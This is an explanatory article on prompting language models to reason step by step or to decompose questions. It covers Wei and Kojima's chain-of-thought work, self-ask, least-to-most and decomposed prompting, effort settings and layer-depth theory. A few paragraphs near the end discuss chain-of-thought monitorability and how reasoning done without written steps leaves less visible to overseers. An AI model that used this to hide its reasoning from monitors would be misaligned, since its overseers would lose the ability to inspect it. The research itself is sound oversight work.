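# Prompting a language model to vary its reasoning effort and ask itself questions, compared with built-in reasoning

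## What does it mean to ask a model to think longer or to question itself?

Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate text that a large language model generates before it gives its final answer. A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. For years, users have raised the effort by adding a request to the question, such as "work step by step", "think hard" or "split this into smaller questions and answer those first". Since late 2024, companies have also trained models to write long reasoning without any request, and they offer the amount of it as a setting with names like low, medium and high. People still widely use the older requests, and it is not obvious how much they help a model that already reasons.

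"Thinking" and "asking itself questions" are terms from human psychology, so they need some care when applied to a model. When a model "thinks longer", it generates more text before its final answer, and when it "asks itself questions", that text includes questions followed by answers.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word and sometimes a piece of a longer one. IEEE Spectrum explained in a May 2025 article that these models use statistical probabilities to predict the next token in a string. The model starts with the user's text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

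Whatever the model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. If it writes a name first, it has to work out that name from the prompt alone, but if it writes a date first, it works out the name from both the prompt and the date. If the date is wrong, the model still uses it to work out the name.

In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing intermediate steps. Until 2022 this was the normal way to test a language model on a sum or a puzzle, and the results were often poor.

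### Two prompts from 2022

A common way to prompt a model was to show it a few solved examples before the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the examples, adding the working to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the paper's version also explains that 2 cans of 3 is 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 after seeing the ordinary examples, but after seeing the worked ones it writes out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

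On GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems, eight worked examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% without retraining. The team also tested whether the order of steps and answer mattered, using a smaller Google model called LaMDA. It solved 6.5% of GSM8K with examples that showed only the answers, 14.3% with the steps before the answer and 6.1% with the steps after it. The steps helped only when they came first, as one would expect from a system that can only use text it has already produced.

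A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. To get the final answer, they gave the model a second prompt containing the question and the generated steps, ending with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. Using eight hand-written worked examples instead brought the same model to 93.0%.

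Both methods are called chain-of-thought prompting, a term for any prompt that uses instructions or worked examples to make a model write out steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues used the word "reasoning" in their title but left open whether the network is actually reasoning when it produces such steps. The rest of this subject does not depend on the answer.

### Models that reason without being asked

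On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of steps before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't mention steps. An ordinary model is trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length first. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared the two kinds on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum setting, so the 74% is weak evidence of how well o1 does when it reasons only briefly.

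A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI decided to show users a model-generated summary rather than the raw trace, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek instead released its DeepSeek-R1 models for anyone to download and described their training in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This openness is a large part of why so much research on reasoning traces uses that family of models.

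### One question, several ways to answer it

Answering the question "Who was US president when superconductivity was discovered?" requires first finding the year of the discovery, which the question doesn't give, and then finding who was president that year. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials at very low temperature, in 1911, when William Howard Taft was president.

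The outputs that follow are invented illustrations, and no particular model produced them. With direct answering, the whole output is a name:

> William Howard Taft.

A reader who doubts the answer has no reasoning to check. If the model had confused the discovery of superconductivity with Kamerlingh Onnes's Nobel Prize in 1913, the year Woodrow Wilson took office, it might have answered "Woodrow Wilson" just as confidently.

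Add "Let's think step by step" and an ordinary model might produce this:

> Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in Leiden in 1911. The US president in 1911 was William Howard Taft. So the answer is William Howard Taft.

A prompt can also request explicit follow-up questions, a format that researchers call self-ask:

> When did physicists discover superconductivity? In 1911. Who was US president in 1911? William Howard Taft. So the answer is William Howard Taft.

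A reasoning model gets the bare question with no extra words. At low effort its trace might run to a single line:

> Superconductivity: Onnes, 1911. President in 1911: Taft.

At high effort the trace might wander further before the same answer appears:

> I need the year superconductivity was discovered. Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in mercury at Leiden in 1911. Or was it 1913? No, he won the Nobel Prize in 1913. Taft was president from March 1909 to March 1913, which includes all of 1911. Could the question mean the theory of superconductivity? That came in 1957, under Eisenhower, but "discovered" points to the phenomenon itself. The answer is Taft.

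Some of that extra text is useful checking, since a model could easily make the 1913 mix-up, and some of it is padding. Real traces on easy questions can contain much more padding. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds to correctly answer whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

The example illustrates the formats well but is much weaker evidence that they help. The big gains of 2022 came on arithmetic and symbol puzzles. The closest match to the Taft question in those papers is StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts (would a pear sink in water?). There PaLM improved from 68.6% to above 75% with worked examples, but GPT-3 stayed at about 65%. Kojima and colleagues got a best score of 54.3% with direct answering and 54.8% with their phrase, both close to chance. Writing out steps cannot do much for a model that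 lacks the facts.

### Prompt, setting and training

The amount of reasoning in an answer depends on choices made in three places, and people who talk about "making the model think harder" often don't distinguish between them.

The prompt is the one control available to any user, who can change it in plain words with each message. Prompting can also change how much some reasoning models think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to suppress it. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and tells developers to measure it on their own traffic.

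An effort setting is a parameter that the developer sends alongside the prompt. OpenAI's values are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning workloads, does not accept "none", so a developer cannot switch its reasoning off. Anthropic offers five levels from low to max, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar control called the thinking level. The setting affects cost because OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, even though the developer never sees them. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of these tokens.

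None of these settings sets a fixed amount of reasoning. All three companies describe models that reason less on easy requests and more on hard ones at any given level. Anthropic's version goes furthest, because its adaptive thinking mode lets the model determine for each request whether to reason, as well as for how long. At the low and medium levels, the model may answer a simple factual question without reasoning, and the Taft question could well be one of those. At high, which is Anthropic's default, the model almost always reasons, and at the two levels above that it always does.

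A token budget, which is a stated or enforced limit on the number of reasoning tokens, is a cruder control. The closest equivalent in the current OpenAI and Google interfaces is a cap on all the tokens in a response, including reasoning. According to Google, this cap cuts the response off without changing how the model allocates its reasoning. A developer who sets it too low can pay for a long trace and receive no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

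Training happens before anyone uses the model, and it determines what the model does by default and how it responds to the other two controls. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, shows this most clearly. Its designers used one fixed template throughout training, which told the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part, but not how long to reason. As training rewarded correct final answers, the responses grew steadily longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The team also doubled the maximum length late in the run, which helped.) Because the template stayed the same, the change had to come from the model.

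The three overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Anthropic mentions, in a passage about caching, that its system writes the effort value into the prompt, so the setting reaches the model as text, much as "think hard" does. Anthropic has probably trained the model on what the effort values mean, whereas "think hard" relies on whatever the model learned from ordinary language. That would fit Anthropic's advice to use the effort setting first, as "a calibrated control rather than a wording-sensitive instruction".

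### How long, and how divided

The length of a model's reasoning is separate from how it divides a problem, as the Taft outputs show. The step-by-step version is 25 words long and the version with follow-up questions is 23. Both contain the same two facts in the same order, but only the version with follow-up questions states the sub-questions. The high-effort trace is more than twice as long as either, yet it divides the problem into the same two steps, finding the year and then the president. The rest of the trace consists of doubts about the year and about what the question means.

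Decomposition prompting means prompting a model to split a problem into sub-questions, answer them and combine the answers. This nearly always makes the output longer than a direct answer. If a decomposition prompt beats direct answering, the gain might therefore come from the splitting or from the extra text, which a simple "think step by step" prompt would also have produced. Experiments can separate these explanations by comparing a decomposition prompt with one that also produces steps but doesn't dictate the split.

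Reasoning models blur the distinction further, because training seems to affect both how much they reason and how they go about it. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes, and change approach when stuck. But the effort settings control only the amount of reasoning. A developer can move from medium to high by changing one word, but anyone who wants the model to establish the year before it considers the president still has to write that into the prompt.

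## Why does writing out steps help a model?

In Wei and colleagues' test, written steps helped only when they came before the answer, so they must contribute something to it. The most developed explanation of what they contribute is about how much work a model can do in sequence before it produces a token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information for every token from the tokens before it, and a small network then computes something from the result. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, and the top layer yields the probabilities for the next token. A layer processes all the tokens of a question at the same time, so a longer question adds parallel work but no extra layers. A model with 80 layers can therefore do about 80 rounds of work, one after another,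 before starting its answer, however long the question is.

A written token gets around this limit because it becomes input to the next pass, which can use all 80 layers to build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Fifty written tokens allow up to 4,000 rounds in sequence. The text also works as memory, since later attention steps can retrieve any earlier result from it.

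### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under cup 3 in a row of five, and someone swaps the cups in these positions: 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 2. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces this:

> 5, 5, 2, 4, 4, 5, 2, 1

The model needs only the previous number and the next swap to write each number. A list of 1,000 swaps takes longer, but no step is harder. However, errors carry forward. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

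A model that answers at once must work out the ball's final position by its top layer. If it handled one swap per layer, it would run out of layers on any long list. Combining neighbouring swaps is faster. Together, the first two swaps move whatever is under cup 1 to position 4, cup 3 to 5, cup 4 to 1 and cup 5 to 3, and leave cup 2 alone. The model could work out all four such pairs at the same time, merge them into two groups of four swaps, and then merge those. That takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten for 1,000. The model would have to track all five cups instead of one, because the ball's position halfway through the list is still unknown. The number of rounds also still grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

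Ten rounds would fit easily into a large model, but the model still has to learn this method in training. Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a version of the problem in which each item in the list rearranges all five objects. Models that gave only the answer mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing among five options, while models that wrote the running result after every item learned the task.

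Li and colleagues also trained a third group of models to predict the same intermediate results, but without letting them write those results into their own input. This tested whether the second group did better only because each intermediate result was an extra training signal. The third group did better than the answer-only models but worse than the models that wrote their steps, and the gap was large when the models had few layers. The same held for two other tasks that seem to need sequential work: repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime, and computing the output of a random logic circuit. On a task that splits easily into parallel parts, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, shallow models did reasonably well without writing steps, at least on shorter lists. In all these tests, the researchers scored the written steps by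 checking whether the model predicted every token of a correct chain, rather than letting it write its own.

### How many steps are enough

The general results come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. One of its classes, TC⁰, contains the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input, as long as the number of gates grows only polynomially. Adding up a list of whole numbers is in TC⁰. Following the ball is probably not. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as anything in a larger class, NC¹, in which the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ contained the five-cup problem, the two classes would be the same. Theorists believe that they differ,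 but nobody has proved it. (Five cups is the smallest number that works. With four, the problem is in TC⁰.)

Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how this limit changes with the number of steps the model writes before answering.

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | When n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
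|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | At most the problems a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed number of states, such as following the ball |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Among others, whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

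The second row shows that a few steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps helps, and Li and colleagues offer a reason. If a model writes ten tokens and each can be one of two symbols, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A parallel machine could try them all at once and keep the consistent one, so writing the chain adds nothing that parallel work couldn't do. With 1,000 such tokens, there are far too many possible chains to try at once.

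The gains further down the table come from constructions in which the transformer does one small step of a computation per token. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. In Li and colleagues' construction, the transformer computes one gate of a circuit per token. The attention step fetches the gate's two inputs from the text, the small network computes the output, and the model writes it for later gates to use. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore compute anything a circuit with T gates can compute, provided T grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

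Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs assume that each attention unit averages equally over the tokens it selects, that it cannot attend to the current token, and that normalisation is slightly more general than in real transformers. They also let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Their limits on what transformers can do hold without the first three assumptions, but their constructions need them. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, which is closer to real hardware, but allow different weights for each input length. The limits are tighter with fixed precision. Without steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot determine whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

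Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The limits apply only as inputs grow without bound. For any particular length, some large enough network could answer directly.

That last point weakens the theory as an explanation of the 2022 results. The cafeteria problem needs only one subtraction and one addition, and the PaLM model that gained so much from worked examples has more than a hundred layers, so it seems unlikely that PaLM failed such problems because it ran out of layers.

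### Facts that rarely appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski et al., 2023) offers a different explanation, based on what the training data contain. Its example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Plenty of text says that Paris is the capital of France, and plenty describes the weather in Paris, but much less connects the phrase "capital of France" directly to an oceanic climate. If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", its next prediction can draw on the great deal it has learned about Paris.

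In probability terms, let A be the capital of France, B the city and C the climate. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(C | B),

where the sum runs over all possible cities. A model that has often seen A with B, and B with C, has good estimates of both factors on the right. It may have a poor estimate of the left side, because it has rarely seen A with C. When the model writes B down, it uses the two good estimates in place of the poor one. The question about Taft has the same structure. Text about superconductivity often mentions 1911 and text about 1911 often mentions Taft, but very little text mentions both Taft and superconductivity.

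Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through an intermediate variable reduces error for a simple chain of variables in which the training samples show only neighbours together. They then trained a language model on artificial data from larger networks of linked variables, with each sample showing only some of the variables. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables shown together influenced each other directly.

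The data account explains why steps help on short questions better than the layer limit does. It also fits the weak results on StrategyQA, since the model must already know each link. But it does little to explain the cups example, because a model that has learned what a swap does has every fact it needs and still cannot track a thousand swaps at once. The two accounts are compatible, and a long problem about real-world facts could involve both difficulties.

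### Dots in place of steps

If written steps help because they carry intermediate results, a row of meaningless dots should not help. Early evidence fit this prediction. When Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only dots before its answer, one for each step the problem would need, it scored no better than when it answered directly.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write dots before answering and found puzzles that the models could solve only with the dots. One puzzle was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The dots helped only with certain kinds of training. When the researchers mixed in examples whose steps depended on the results of earlier steps, the models' scores with dots stayed at the baseline for lists of 12 and 14 numbers.

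This is consistent with the layer account. Each dot adds a position in the text, and each position goes through all the layers and can look back at the question, so a hundred dots give the model a hundred more positions where it can compute in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the question is, so they can't carry a result into the next pass, and the model still has only as many sequential rounds as it has layers. The extra parallel computation suits the three-number puzzle, where different positions can check different triples at the same time. It should help much less with the cups, where each location of the ball depends on the previous one.

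Large recent models gain from filler text without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with filler between the question and the answer. On questions that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step task about letter positions, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as one would expect, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so it cannot use those earlier dots to work on the question.

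When a prompt makes a model write more and its answers improve, a few points of the improvement may come from the extra token positions, regardless of the content. But a prompt that elicited only padding would help much less than one that elicited the steps.

### Answers with nothing written

Recent models can also do more in a single pass than the early results suggested. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this by requiring immediate answers to questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, which makes two "hops". Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that models could not have memorised the combinations, and checked that always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%.

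GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts with filler, a count from 1 to 300, added after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

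The Gemini figures need some caution because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This setup is unlike normal use, which could have lowered the score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned but the service did not return the reasoning, which would have raised the score.

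Hardly any text connects Tesla's age at death with radon, so a model asked which element has that atomic number can't rely on a direct association. If it answers correctly without writing out steps, it has probably represented something like the number 86 in its layers. How the model learned the facts also seems to matter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment in which Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were taught invented facts, to rule out memorised answers. The models could not combine two invented facts in one pass, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned in the ordinary way. A model can therefore recall each fact and still fail to combine them. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens, as the share of multi-step questions a model gets wrong despite answering all the sub-questions correctly.

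The drop from two steps to four is what we would expect from the layer limit, and two of Greenblatt's side experiments help explain it. In one, models had to recall several separate facts and add them up, which they can do in parallel. They did better on these questions than on chained questions with the same number of facts, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. In the other, the prompt included tables with all the facts needed for each step, and repeated both the tables and the question. Opus 4.5 then answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-step questions. So the model had enough layers for four lookups in a row when the facts were in the prompt. Recalling facts from its own weights probably uses more layers, or works well only in some of them.

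One of the test questions came from the AI researcher Leo Gao, who doubted that future models would learn to combine facts without written steps. In January 2023, he proposed asking for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

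Models get better at reasoning without written steps partly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict ordinary text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as base-model perplexity falls, meaning as the base model gets better at predicting the next token. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who oversee them by reading that reasoning will see less of it.

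Models have not become much deeper in the meantime. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) proposed measuring the longest run of sequential computation that a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. For a standard transformer, this is proportional to the number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) refined the measure and found that it has grown slowly in models with public weights. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Recent models therefore seem to have gained more from using their layers better than from having extra ones, although companies such as Google do not publish the depth of their best models.

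Developers could also add sequential work without adding text, by running the same layers several times before each token. *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra is such a looped transformer, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, with one loop for each step. In practice, it would need a very large number of loops to compete with written steps. The chief scientist's factor of two also applies to Astra, whereas a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens gives a model up to 5,000 times as much sequential work as a single pass.

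## How can a prompt make a model break a problem into smaller questions?

A prompt can include solved examples worked out as questions and answers, and the model will usually copy the format. It can also instruct the model to make a plan or ask itself questions. A developer can also write a program that sends each piece of the problem to the model separately. Researchers developed the methods below between 2022 and 2025 on ordinary models, and several of them target one particular kind of failure.

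### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

That failure is the one that the compositionality gap measures. Written as a ratio, it is:

compositionality gap = (questions with every sub-answer right but the final answer wrong) ÷ (questions with every sub-answer right)

Suppose a model answers 100 two-step questions and also answers each sub-question separately. If it gets both sub-questions right in 60 cases, but the full question right in only 45 of those, the gap is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The other 40 questions don't count, because the model was missing a fact.

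Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better*, the gap did not shrink as the models got bigger. Press's team called this surprising and concluded that larger models stored and retrieved more facts but were no better at combining them.

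That finding was about GPT-3 and holds only partly for later models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four short tasks, such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the 70-billion model did as well as the instruction-tuned version of the largest. On a longer list of tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed to combine facts it knew in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task.

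The newest models can often combine two facts without writing anything down, as Greenblatt's test showed, but *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that the gap persists in recent frontier models and traces it to the training data. In its experiment, a model trained on invented biographies answered 97% of one-step questions correctly and almost none of the two-step ones. Adding two-step questions to the pretraining data helped the model answer new questions about the people in them, but not about anyone else.

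*Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that the standard measure can mistake shaky recall for a failure to combine facts. A model may answer a sub-question correctly once without knowing the fact reliably, and then fail the full question for that reason. *Composition Collapse* therefore counts only cases in which the model knows the individual facts reliably.

The layer account in the previous section is consistent with part of the remaining failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the linking fact correctly, but its higher layers often did not use it. Writing the linking fact down avoids this. In a test designed to exclude shortcuts, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) found that GPT-4o combined facts it knew in 92.8% of cases with written steps and 7.6% without them. Ordinary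 chain-of-thought prompting closed most of the gap for that model, so a prompt that asks for explicit sub-questions is worth using only if it does better.

### Self-ask, line by line

Press's team proposed self-ask in the same paper. The prompt begins with one or more solved questions in a fixed format and then gives the new question in the same format. Here is the template from the teaching site Learn Prompting, filled in with the question about Taft:

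| Label in the template | Who fills it in | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user | Who was US president when superconductivity was discovered? |
| Are follow up questions needed here | The model | Yes |
| Follow up | The model | When did physicists discover superconductivity? |
| Intermediate answer | The model or a search engine | In 1911 |
| Follow up | The model | Who was US president in 1911? |
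| Intermediate answer | The model or a search engine | William Howard Taft |
| So the final answer is | The model | William Howard Taft |

The user's prompt ends just after the second label, so the model must first write whether the question needs splitting. In principle this lets it answer an easy question directly, but in this template's solved example the label is followed by "Yes", and a model that copies its examples will probably write "Yes" too. A user who wants the model to decide for each question can add an easy example with "No" after the label.

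The model then writes follow-up questions one at a time, answering each before writing the next. In the Taft case, it needs the year from one answer before it can write the question about who was president in 1911. After each answer, it writes either another question or the final line, so it also determines the number of sub-questions.

The labels make it easy to add a search engine. When the model reaches "Intermediate answer", the software can pause it, send the follow-up question to Google, paste in the result and let the model continue. An ordinary chain of thought has no such marker, so the software would have to guess where one step ends and which part to look up. The Decoder reports that GPT-3 with Google could answer questions that neither could answer alone. To test this, Press's team wrote Bamboogle, which *ARBOR* (2026) describes as 125 handmade two-step questions that search engines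 struggle to answer directly, although Wikipedia contains the evidence for each one.

Self-ask doesn't work when neither the model nor the search engine has the missing facts. Learn Prompting gives the example "Why is my internet connection slow, and how can I improve it?" The model output said that follow-up questions were needed, then listed questions for the customer, such as when the problem occurs and how many devices are connected. These are sensible customer service questions, but the model answered neither them nor the original question.

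In the original tests, self-ask beat both direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting on several sets of multi-step questions, with and without Google. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (Su, Le and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, on two such sets. The scores come from a fairly small earlier evaluation and give the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

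| Method | Searches for documents? | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | No | 30% | 19% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and searches | Yes | 28% | 23% |
| ITER-RETGEN, which uses the model's whole draft as a search query | Yes | 36% | 26% |
| Self-ask | Yes | 37% | 28% |

Self-ask beats chain-of-thought prompting by 7 and 9 points on the two sets, but it also had documents to read. It beats ITER-RETGEN, which had documents but no sub-questions, by only 1 or 2 points. Much of the apparent gain from asking questions here could therefore come from looking things up. Search alone doesn't explain everything, though, since ReAct also searched and did worse than chain-of-thought prompting on one of the sets.

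### Planning the whole split in advance

In self-ask, the model writes each question after the previous one has been answered. In least-to-most prompting, it lists all the sub-questions at the start, from easiest to hardest, with the original question last. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) takes the name from educational psychology, where it describes teaching with a progressive sequence of prompts. Usually, one prompt produces the list, and software then sends the model the sub-questions one at a time, each with all the earlier questions and answers.

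In their simplest test, Zhou and colleagues asked a model to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The least-to-most prompt showed the model how to solve "think, machine" first and then extend that answer by one letter. On lists of 12 words, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 74.0% right with this prompt and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. The examples in both prompts had no more than three words. To check whether the difference came from the least-to-most prompt being longer, the researchers gave the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples, but it reached only 38.4%.

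Least-to-most prompting had its most striking result on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands in simple English into actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The hard version tests commands whose action sequences are longer than any in the training data. On these, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% with plain examples. The least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompts contained the same 14 examples of translated commands with their working, and least-to-most added only the step that splits a long command into short ones. SCAN is therefore unusually good evidence that splitting a problem can help beyond writing out the steps.

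The gains were much smaller on the GSM8K math problems, where least-to-most raised accuracy from about 61% to 62.4%. Almost all of the improvement came from long problems. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that need at least five steps, but fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on two-step problems.

Plan-and-solve prompting also asks for a plan, but it uses no examples and takes only one request to the model. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction that begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan" and then tells the model to carry out the plan. The aim was to stop the model from skipping steps, an error found in 12 of 100 sampled GSM8K answers. Misunderstanding the problem was more common, at 27 answers, and a plan helps less with that.

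Averaged over six sets of math problems, text-davinci-003 scored 70.4% with "Let's think step by step" and 72.9% with the planning prompt. A longer version of the planning prompt, which added instructions to extract the variables and calculate carefully, reached 76.7%. A prompt with eight hand-written worked examples reached 77.6%.

That advantage seems to have disappeared in later models. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model without built-in reasoning, across mathematics, programming, writing and factual questions. Plan-and-solve scored slightly below chain-of-thought prompting on every benchmark, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Newer models have probably learned to write decent steps however they are asked for them, so careful wording helps less.

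### A separate prompt for each kind of step

All the methods so far assume that the same model can answer every sub-question once the prompt has split the problem. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found cases where it can't. GPT-3 had trouble with steps such as finding the fourth letter of a word, and a few examples of a larger task that included this step didn't teach the model to do it.

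In decomposed prompting, the main prompt only has the model list the sub-tasks and label each one. A small control program uses the label to send each sub-task to a handler, which can be another prompt with its own examples or ordinary software such as a search engine or calculator. To join the fourth letters of several words, the system would use one handler to separate the words, another to find the fourth letter of each, and a third to join the letters. Khot and colleagues split the second step further, using one prompt to list the letters with their positions and another to pick from the list. A task can also be split into smaller versions of itself. To reverse a long list, for example, the system halves it repeatedly until the pieces are short enough to reverse correctly.

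This approach kept accuracy on the letter task close to 100% as the number of words grew, while chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts became less accurate. Writing the entire procedure as one long chain-of-thought prompt also gave worse results, so the benefit came both from the steps and from using separate prompts, each with room for more and better-chosen examples.

Another of their experiments shows that a method can gain many points by making the final answer easier to find, without improving the reasoning. They kept the ordinary chain of thought for math problems but used a second prompt to extract the final answer. The score rose from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K, because the original scoring software looked for a number after the words "answer is" and missed correct answers that were worded differently.

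### Questions that add context

Some prompts add questions without dividing the problem. In step-back prompting, the model first answers a more general question and then uses that answer as background. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Estella Leopold went to which school between Aug 1954 and Nov 1954?" Few documents discuss those particular months, so the general question is about Leopold's education history, and the model finds the right period in the answer. For a physics problem about the pressure of a gas, the general question is which principle applies, and the model writes down the ideal gas law before calculating.

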